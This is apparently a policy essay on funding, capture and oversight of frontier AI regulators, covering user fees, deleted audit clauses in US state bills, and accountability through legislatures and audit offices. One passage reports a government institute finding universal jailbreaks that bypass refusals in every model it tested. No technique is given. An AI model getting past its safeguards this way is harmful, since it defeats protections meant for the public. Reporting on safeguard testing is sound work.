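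The United States has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was more than $4 million. Fees pay for roughly two thirds of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work on human drugs, and in return the FDA agreed to targets for its decision times. The 40 reviews in the staffing example would cost about $158,000 each, a small fraction of the drug fee.

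The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, and that user fees from drug companies had let the FDA hire more reviewers.

Critics say that the fees also made the FDA too eager to please the industry, which negotiates the targets with the agency every five years. The evidence is mixed. Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005) found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons after the fees began. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If it is right, the deadlines did more harm than the fees, and an AI agency could charge developers without promising them a decision by a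 fixed date.

For the first ten years, Congress also required the FDA to spend the fees on reviewing new drugs and not on monitoring drugs already on sale. An AI agency with the same restriction could have plenty of staff to review launches but almost none to investigate a stolen model.

New York and Illinois avoid some of these problems. New York charges large developers for the cost of the office that administers its law, much as its financial regulator already charges banks and insurers. Illinois will also charge large developers a fee. Neither state approves models before release, so the developers that pay are not waiting for a favourable decision.

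An office funded by AI developers has very few payers. If one developer covered 40% of the office's costs and then moved its business or disputed the bill, the office could lose that money in the middle of an investigation. Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the budget before dividing it among the developers, and by including a reserve for unpaid bills. They should also keep some tax funding so that the office can still work in a year when a large developer refuses to pay.

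### Can a government keep up?

The British institute's published work shows that a government body can keep up with AI companies well enough to check them. It is the best test of the claim, often made by people who favour private auditors, that governments will always be too far behind to do so.

The AI Security Institute has measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models in hacking ability. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No single developer is well placed to provide this comparison, because each has an interest in how its own models rank. The comparison is useful to officials, who now know that they may have less than half a year between a dangerous ability appearing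 in a closed model and becoming available to everyone.

The institute can also find faults in developers' safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's refusals across many requests, in every system it had tested. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The government could therefore see that safeguards were improving but could still be bypassed. The institute's study of how AI models persuade people was published in *Science*, so its work also meets scientific standards outside government.

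A weaker version of the claim is harder to answer. In November 2026 the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But developers do not have that proof either, so the warning is a reason to doubt any highly confident adequacy assessment, whether it comes from a government, an auditor or the company.

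The institute also built its record under unusually favourable conditions, with a large budget and companies that mostly let it see their models early. It could measure open-weight models without anyone's permission, but when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September, the institute's 100 technical staff could not make up for the missing access. The AI Office has a legal right to the models but a much smaller technical team.

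## Preventing regulatory capture

Even an agency with plenty of experts can end up serving the companies it supervises, a problem known as regulatory capture. In AI policy, people use the term both for rules that are too weak and for rules so strict that only the largest companies can meet them.

### Two definitions of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The standard example is a licensing rule that keeps out new competitors. Stigler later proposed inferring a law's purpose from its effects, on the assumption that legislators meant to benefit whoever gained.

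The problem with Stigler's method is that almost every regulation benefits somebody. If the Illinois audit law enriches accounting firms, the method would suggest that accountants were behind it, even if they had no part in passing it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
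- show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". The letter shows only what one lawyer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss's strict test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down their intentions. They accept that risk because they think false accusations are far more common.

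Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it should. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer. The difference matters for AI laws, because a disclosure law that lost its audit clause to lobbying may still be worth keeping.

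Defining the public interest is the hardest part of identifying capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This standard would work well for judging an agency that neglected to enforce an audit law. It doesn't help when an audit clause was dropped from a bill before the vote, because the dispute is then about what the statute should have said.

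### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February of that year. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

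| Channel | What the experts described | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign money | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Dependence on industry information | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Dependence on industry information | Influencing academic researchers | 10 |
| Dependence on industry information | Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
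| Shared outlook | Deference to executives' expertise or social standing | 7 |

The experts disagreed about a fourth channel, the movement of staff between government and industry. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official and critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Other interviewees thought such moves were not yet a major issue but would become one once there were rules to interpret.

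These counts show how many experts named a channel and don't measure how much it changed any law. The sample is small, and the researchers partly chose people who were easy to reach. The interviews took place before the industry's large campaign funds existed, so the low figure for donations is probably out of date. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

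An agency's dependence on companies for information is hard to fix. One interviewee said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else. Hiring experts helps an agency respond, but many of those experts will have come from the same companies and may share their assumptions about which risks are serious. Influence through a shared outlook is also the hardest kind to prove, because an official who sincerely agrees with the industry needs no inducement. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, such agreement counts as capture only if the industry deliberately cultivated it and it harmed the public.

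### Who removed the audit clauses?

Three American bills would have required AI developers to hire outside auditors, but the requirement was removed from each. To apply the test for capture, we assume that the public interest is to have an outsider check whether a developer keeps its safety promises, if the check is worth its cost. A critic could rebut this by showing that no competent auditors exist or that audits would find nothing.

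California's S.B. 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month. Large developers fought the bill, but CoinGeek reports that Anthropic objected in particular to two other provisions, which would have allowed lawsuits before any harm occurred and created a state division to police frontier models. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* cites a governance specialist who said that companies like Anthropic played a significant role in watering the bill down. The audit clause remained in the bill. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models but did not object to audits.

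Newsom may also have been protecting jobs. According to CoinGeek, an order he signed in 2023 listed California as home to 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, warned that the bill might drive companies to incorporate elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar argument in its letter opposing the bill. A governor's own concern for the local economy is not evidence of capture, but giving way to a company's threat to leave might be.

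**California's S.B. 53** followed in 2025, after the expert group Newsom convened had recommended third-party assessments. In July, a State Assembly committee added yearly audits, delayed until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer required audits. A later Assembly analysis lists their removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

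That is the best evidence in any of the three cases, because officials recorded the reason at the time. The passage does not name the opponents or show that they objected to the audits specifically. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that OpenAI had complained about regulation stifling innovation, and that two new political funds, one of them Meta's, had started up to oppose AI rules shortly before the amendment. After the audits were removed, Meta praised the law as "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

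A start date of 2030 had already dealt with the shortage of auditors, which is the innocent explanation. Legislators could still reply that they did not need to decide in 2025 what companies should do in 2030.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the State Senate printed in March 2025 required large developers to hire an auditor every year and to show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, which is more than Illinois now requires. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, was still describing the audit in a talk, *Frontier Model Safety*, less than two weeks before the legislature's deadline of 12 June, but the version that both chambers then passed did not include it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is therefore mistaken in saying that New York passed the audit requirement and later removed it.

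Most of the visible campaign against the bill came after the clause was deleted. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the bill. These ran from late June, too late to have caused the deletion. The group's lobbying contracts, worth more than $250,000 over the year, might have played some part. Engine, which represents startups, complained about the audit duty during the June session in *State AI patchwork takes shape*, and MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) mentions concerns about cost and effectiveness. None of this establishes who secured the deletion.

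Practical objections were also stronger in New York than in California. The audit duty would have begun 90 days after the bill became law, and there were no agreed standards for such audits. The sponsors may have dropped the duty to save the rest of the bill. They still seem to think it has value, because a bill from one of them, Senator Gounardes, has been before the New York State Senate since May 2026 and would add a yearly outside check.

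The clause would probably not have lasted in any case. AI companies urged Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the act closer to California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She proposed replacing almost the whole text with California's. A state that copies another's law also copies whatever lobbyists achieved there. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators won back some provisions, such as the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, but lost the ban on releasing unsafe models.

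| Clause | How it was lost | Evidence that industry caused the loss |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 1047 | Veto of the whole bill, September 2024 | Companies opposed the bill, but little links them to the loss of the audit |
| S.B. 53 | Amendment, by September 2025 | An official analysis attributes it to opponents' concerns |
| RAISE Act | Amendment, by 12 June 2025 | Objections on record, but nothing to show whose mattered |

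Only S.B. 53 comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. If the law meets that test, the capture was weak, because it still requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Why would a company support audits?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, began supporting bills about audits. Both endorsed the Illinois act, which the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed, arguing that there were no certified auditors or settled methods. Both companies also supported California's S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. In September OpenAI announced that it supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would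 require independent audits of AI models* says this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind.

The companies may have been choosing the mildest rules available. Supporting S.B. 813 commits a developer to nothing, because assessment under it is voluntary. The NYU Stern center calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest", since it measures a company against its own framework, and in several of those frameworks companies say only what they "may" do. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that large companies might like to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them.

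Stigler's version of this argument, in which big companies use regulation to keep out small ones, does not fit the FRONTIER Act well. The Act's most demanding duty, the adequacy assessment, applies only to the very largest developers, so OpenAI would be asking for a burden that its smaller competitors would escape. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades. It warns that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, might try to influence a central AI regulator to protect their own work. These groups might well do so for rules on legal or medical chatbots, but they have little reason to care how an auditor checks a test of a model's biological weapons risk.

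The more serious suspicion is that companies want a federal law because it would remove the state ones, including the Illinois audit requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill does not make the removal of state rules depend on the federal duties meant to replace them. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules would not come back. A company could therefore support the bill and, if a trade group later challenged those federal rules successfully, end up with fewer obligations than it has now. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that restores a state's rules whenever the matching federal duty is struck down.

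A more generous reading is that the companies and the public wanted the same thing. Fortune (2026) published the argument that independent verification would give customers a reason to trust a model and let insurers cover AI risks they cannot now assess. A developer that already works with outside evaluators would pay little extra for a compulsory audit and would gain if careless rivals had to undergo one too. After the summer's testing incidents, such a developer also had reason to fear that one company's accident would bring harsh rules for everybody.

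The Illinois endorsements are easier to explain this way. If OpenAI and Anthropic had only wanted to avoid state audits, they could have let the trade groups defeat the bill. But Wei and colleagues note that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, so an endorsement is weak evidence on its own. It would be better evidence if a company took positions against its own interests. For example, OpenAI could accept the November revision, which would let the government assign auditors and order corrections, or support a federal audit that left state audits in place.

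Self-interested support is not capture if the public also gains, as when a company backs an audit to reassure its customers. But if a company backs an audit to get a better one abolished, and succeeds, that could well meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

### Money in elections

The industry's political spending now far exceeds what governments spend on testing its products. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, more than twelve times CAISI's yearly allocation. By February 2026 Meta had committed $65 million to political groups of its own. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the spending on November's elections, so the final totals will be higher.

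Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. OpenAI as a company was endorsing audit bills while Brockman, one of its founders, was paying to defeat Bores, who had written one.

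Spending of this kind may have most of its effect before any bill reaches a vote. A legislator who has watched the fund spend millions against Bores may decide not to introduce an audit bill. Nobody can measure how often that happens, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

American law lets the FAA delegate much of aircraft certification to the manufacturer's own employees. An FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

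Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing extended the software to work at low speeds, which made it more dangerous. The company later admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about this change. Those officials, who were responsible for training requirements, left the software out of their training report, and airline pilots learned little or nothing about it.

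A House committee investigated and, in its 2020 findings, cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with delegated duties reported undue pressure. Boeing had also lobbied for a 2018 law that expanded delegation, but the law came too late to affect the MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017.

Carpenter's measure of the public interest works here because Congress had told the FAA to ensure that aircraft were safe. The evidence of intent is also unusually good, at least for the concealment. But the influence came mainly through information, not bribery or the promise of jobs. Defenders of delegation can point out that the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the failure. The FAA also had too few people to notice when a delegate left something out.

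Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual delegates and by making it an offence for managers to interfere with their work. AI auditors under the FRONTIER Act would start from a better position because they would not be the developer's employees. But like the FAA, they could miss a change made after they had reached their conclusions. A developer should therefore have to tell its auditor and the agency whenever it alters a model or safeguard that the auditor has already accepted.

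### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks provide the clearest evidence of how much two public bodies can differ in applying the same rules. Many state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance and does not depend on the bank's health. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two supervisors gave the same banks.

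Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in ratings of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. For AI developers, the choice of assessor should therefore matter most in adequacy assessments.

Agarwal and colleagues also investigated why state examiners were softer. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the promise of jobs in banking. Going by online CVs, examiners in lenient states moved into finance less often, perhaps because banks did not want to hire them. Two other explanations were better supported: states were softer when they spent less of their budget on training and when their local economies were weak. When unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal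 ratings grew by about half.

Leniency was associated with worse results. The gap was larger in states where more banks failed, and banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if the federal examiners had been the harsher ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the federal examiners were right, because some bank failures are normal in a healthy banking system.

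The obvious worry for AI is that California officials might go easy on the companies they supervise, because those companies employ their voters and pay state taxes. This would not be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, since the industry need not have done anything, though the public would be just as badly protected. Rules against lobbying would not help, but a second supervisor from outside the state might.

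### Safeguards for each channel

| Safeguard | Channel it narrows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating auditors and agency staff | Shared outlook | Newcomers need months to learn a company's systems |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff moving between government and industry | Can put off scarce experts |
| Publishing contacts and proposed amendments | Lobbying | Informal contacts escape it |
| A funded public advocate | Dependence on industry information | Useless without access to confidential evidence |
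| Overlapping regulators | Any influence that reaches only one of them | Cost, and disputes over who decides |

Rotation breaks up friendships, but the bank study suggests that it isn't enough on its own. Before Congress encouraged alternating examinations in 1994, state and federal supervisors often oversaw the same bank at the same time. When banks switched to alternation, their ratings became more generous than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed.

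Two examiners let fewer faults through if both examine a company every year than if they alternate. Suppose a strict examiner misses 20% of serious faults and a lenient one misses 60%. If they alternate, a fault has on average a 40% chance of getting through a given year's examination. If both examine the company every year and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Even if the lenient examiner finds nothing the strict one missed, the chance is only 20%.

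Having two supervisors protects against capture only if the stricter one can act without the other's agreement. Washington Mutual, a bank with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 after its two federal supervisors had disagreed about it. A congressional investigation largely blamed the delay in acting on their inconsistent oversight. If a state and a federal AI agency both relied on the same auditor's report, they would make the same mistakes as each other, so at least one should be able to order its own tests. A federal law that abolished state audits would remove this protection.

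The evidence for cooling-off periods is weaker than their popularity suggests. The bank study found no sign that the prospect of industry jobs made examiners lenient. But frontier AI has far fewer employers than banking, so an official who hopes for a job at one of five companies may have more reason to please them. A long ban on taking such jobs would keep good people out of government. A narrower rule would do less damage. Former officials could join a developer but, for a year, could not deal with their old agency on its behalf, and new officials could not handle cases about a recent employer.

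Publishing officials' contacts with companies is inexpensive, but most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, and one expected a register of lobbyists' meetings to help only slightly. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* cites calls in other industries for binding rules on dealings between companies and governments. Legislatures could make disclosure more useful by publishing the wording each company asks for as well as the date of the meeting. If New York had done this in June 2025, the public would know who wanted the audit clause deleted and what reasons they gave.

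A public advocate is an official who argues the public's side before a regulator. Many American states have one for electricity prices, because individual customers cannot afford the experts that utilities hire. An AI advocate would need its own technical staff and the right to read unredacted audits. It could then object when a developer proposed an easy test or an agency accepted one. A levy on developers could pay for the advocate, as long as the companies had no say in its budget.

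None of these measures addresses campaign money. The US Supreme Court has protected independent political spending since *Citizens United* in 2010, so Congress can require funds to name their donors but cannot cap what they spend. The best available defence is to require a recorded vote on removing an audit duty and a written reason from whoever proposes it, so that the duty is hard to remove quietly.

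## Holding the regulators to account: legislatures, public auditors, courts and citizens

A regulator can ignore a developer's breach, restrict a developer without good reason, or believe a false account of what happened. Developers will usually expose an unjustified restriction, because it costs them money and they can afford lawyers. Hardly anyone has the same incentive to expose a breach that officials ignored, because the developer has no reason to complain and the public does not know about it. The officials may not know about it either if the developer misled them.

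Suppose a verifier tells the Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act that a developer's biological weapons test is far too easy, and the Under Secretary files the report and does nothing. No one can object until somebody outside the agency finds out.

### What legislators can find out

| Tool | What it can reveal | Limit when findings are secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | How officials explain a decision under questioning | They can decline to answer in public |
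| Subpoena | Documents and testimony that someone has refused to give | Members may be unable to tell voters what they read |
| Confirmation vote | A nominee's plans and ties to the industry | Nominees can promise little about work they cannot discuss |
| Budget | How many staff and tests the agency can afford | Classified programmes may appear only as a total |
| Required report | Whatever the statute lists | Officials can aggregate the details or move them to a classified annex |
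| Expiry date | Whether officials can still justify a power | The evidence for renewal may come only in a closed session |

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators regularly examine a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for voters or interest groups to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, which take less time and direct attention to problems that voters care about. But fire alarms depend on people noticing the problem, as a farmer notices a late subsidy payment. Nobody outside an agency would notice if it left a report about an AI model's biology test unanswered, so AI oversight needs more patrols than Congress usually carries out.

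The investigations planned for 2027 look more like responses to alarms. Democrats will control both chambers, and therefore most subpoenas, from 3 January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members say they will investigate. The entries for late November mostly concern the chip company Nvidia, its compliance with export controls and the return of its chief executive. Senator Andy Kim wants sworn testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and a classified briefing. These matters are serious, but a scandal is unlikely to prompt a committee to ask how many safety reports the Commerce Department has left unanswered.

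A congressional subpoena could obtain many of the passages redacted from published audits. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress, and a company has no automatic right to withhold trade secrets from a committee. A congressional committee could therefore demand the unredacted METR report that Anthropic refused to give British MPs in December. Federal officials are harder to compel, because the Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, decides whether to prosecute them for contempt. The House subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Don McGahn in 2019 and waited more than two years for his testimony.

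The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. Requiring a confirmation hearing could delay the appointment by months, but it would let senators ask which developers the nominee had worked for and how the nominee would define an independent verifier. The delay seems worth it because the Under Secretary would license every verifier in the country.

Congress can also punish the agency by cutting its budget, but this will not produce more investigations if the agency has too few investigators.

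Expiry dates work well for powers that officials might abuse. Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, has had one since 2008, and the intelligence agencies have had to defend the power to Congress at each renewal. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes time limits for individual emergency orders but none for the power to issue them. A five-year limit on that power would make the Commerce Department account for its use. The audit duty should not expire, because developers who disliked the audits could then end them just by blocking renewal in Congress.

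### Should the Senate have an AI committee?

The Senate splits responsibility for AI among several committees. The Commerce Committee oversees CAISI, the Banking Committee oversees export controls, and the Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA, which sets the classified benchmark for the White House's testing procedure. In June 2026, export controls became the administration's strongest means of getting models reviewed, so no single committee was responsible for overseeing the whole effort.

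In 2024 the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group left the work to existing committees. In its roadmap, it only encouraged the executive branch to share updates and the results of studies with Congress. Two years later the administration refused to publish its evaluation framework.

In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the permanent committee system (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a similar committee with leadership shared between the parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

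After the November elections, the idea of a new AI committee became part of the contest for Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, suggesting a select committee with the resources to keep pace with AI. Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, alongside stronger oversight by the existing committees. Giella (2026) also quotes Schumer's spokesperson, who said Schumer was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs but did not mention a new committee. Schumer won on 1 December (ABC News, 2026), so the existing committees will probably keep most of the work.

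Intelligence oversight provides the best argument for a select committee. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee, a temporary Senate panel, investigated abuses by the CIA, FBI and NSA that the existing committees had missed or tolerated. The Senate then created a permanent intelligence committee whose staff can read classified files. An AI committee with cleared staff could compare the NSA's benchmark results with what developers tell the public.

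However, a select committee cannot send bills to the floor unless the Senate decides otherwise, so if it found a problem, it might have to persuade another committee to fix it. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying on a single panel. Hickenlooper also argues that the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", and Republicans would have little reason to cooperate with a panel that existed for that purpose. Sharing leadership between the parties would help, although an evenly divided committee could easily fail to agree on a subpoena. Letting the chair and the vice-chair each issue a few subpoenas alone would stop a president's own party from blocking every inquiry.

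### The European Parliament and the AI Office

The European Parliament has fewer ways to force an answer. Two of its committees run a joint working group on the AI Act, and members can question commissioners and hold hearings. Parliament can also set up a committee of inquiry into failures to apply EU law, but that committee cannot punish a witness who refuses to attend. Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, which is too drastic for a dispute about an unanswered safety report.

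Parliament's control over new rules depends on their legal form. To change the computing threshold for systemic risk, the Commission uses a "delegated act", which Parliament can veto within three months. The procedural rules for AI investigations are an "implementing" regulation, which Parliament cannot veto. Those rules contain the emergency power that the legislature may never have granted. If members objected, Parliament could pass a non-binding resolution or, within about two months of publication, ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the rules.

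By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report to Parliament on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Because the office is part of the Commission, the Commission will be evaluating itself. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's public audit office, could provide a more independent assessment if it examined the office before then.

### A technical adviser for legislators

Legislators who obtain a verifier's report still have to understand it. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from the Office of Representative Don Beyer, Representative Sean Casten says he can judge energy technologies but has less expertise in cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that policymakers who can only approve companies' proposals are not governing democratically, and that they need the capacity to develop policy themselves.

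From 1972 to 1995, Congress had such an adviser, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, sat on its board. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) reports that board members at first placed their own aides inside the office, and that by 1977 the founding director had resigned and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

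The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lost its funding in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting Congress's own spending. The Federation of American Scientists says the office closed because too few members had ever used it. The two explanations are compatible, since an office that few members needed was easy to cut.

Representatives Mark Takano and Jay Obernolte, with three colleagues, introduced a bill in October 2026 to create a successor. It would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, which should help with demand. But Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, notes that the bill specifies no funding and that similar bills have failed. The most recent request was $6 million, enough for about 17 specialists at IFP's estimated cost. Some staff could be scientists on leave from universities or industry for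 up to a year. Some of those working on AI might come from the developers whose audits Congress was discussing, so the office would need to keep them away from questions about their employers.

A rival approach is to build up GAO. In a study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the scientific work of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, but it did not evaluate reviving OTA. GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then announced plans to expand its technology team from 49 analysts to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). GAO's advantage is that members already use it, but it produced fewer than one assessment a year, which did not help legislators who had to vote on an amendment within the week.

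An adviser that works quickly would be most useful while a bill is still a draft. It could have warned members that the FRONTIER Act would not let officials lower the computing threshold. To help with oversight later, it would need permission to read unredacted reports.

### How a public audit office examines algorithms

Public audit offices can start a review without waiting for a complaint. They can sample a regulator's files, check whether officials followed their procedures and repeat some of the work, as the New York State Comptroller did with New York City's hiring-tool law. A frontier AI regulator might receive only ten adequacy reports a year, so auditors could read all of them and ask what officials did next.

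There is no published audit of a frontier AI regulator yet, but the Netherlands Court of Audit has examined algorithms that the government itself uses. It prepared an audit framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), because the government had no set of basic requirements of its own. The framework has five parts:

| Part | A question the auditors might ask |
|---|---|
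| Governance and accountability | Who is responsible if the algorithm goes wrong? |
| Model and data | Has anyone tested it for errors and bias? |
| Privacy | Does the organisation have a legal basis for using personal data? |
| IT controls | Who can get into the system or change it? |
| Ethics | Can affected people understand the result and object to it? |

The Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to select the algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), drawing them from as many public bodies as possible. Some were simple, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions, such as those about housing benefit.

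Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. The police, for example, did not check a crime prediction system for bias. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photos, and could not itself verify how well it worked. The auditors chose the algorithms by risk, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient.

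The auditors also considered the drawbacks of switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank, a public benefits agency, had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

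The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. The audit may have added to the pressure for a register, but a scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud had already made algorithms a national issue. Progress was then slow. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 public bodies reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. The auditors also warned that the bodies had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Many of the 433 systems were still experiments, which makes the low share in the register less alarming, but the figures were self-reported and could easily be incomplete.

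An audit office cannot order anyone to act on its findings. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that a model for predicting welfare fraud might be using gender and neighbourhood. A member of parliament then asked the government about local algorithms. According to Compact, the minister declined to order a national investigation, partly because municipalities were responsible for their own systems.

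GAO has the same limitation. Federal agencies usually carry out 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years, and the ones they leave undone may be the hardest. Under the FRONTIER Act, GAO would report on IVOs each year to one House and one Senate committee and recommend ways to keep IVOs independent. The report would be most useful if it gave figures, such as the share of each IVO's income from its largest client and how often a second assessor confirms the IVO's findings.

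The report need not cover the Under Secretary's own decisions, but a congressional committee can ask GAO to audit an agency at any time, and GAO has a legal right to most agency records. This depends on someone in Congress thinking to ask, so the bill could instead require GAO to check each year what officials had done about every unfavourable report from a verifier.

### What developers can challenge in court

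Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge a rule, a fine or a final emergency order, and an IVO could presumably challenge the loss of its licence. Judges would examine whether the agency acted within its legal powers, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons.

In 2024, the US Supreme Court changed how judges answer the first of these questions. Since its *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves. They can still consider the agency's view, but they do not have to follow it.

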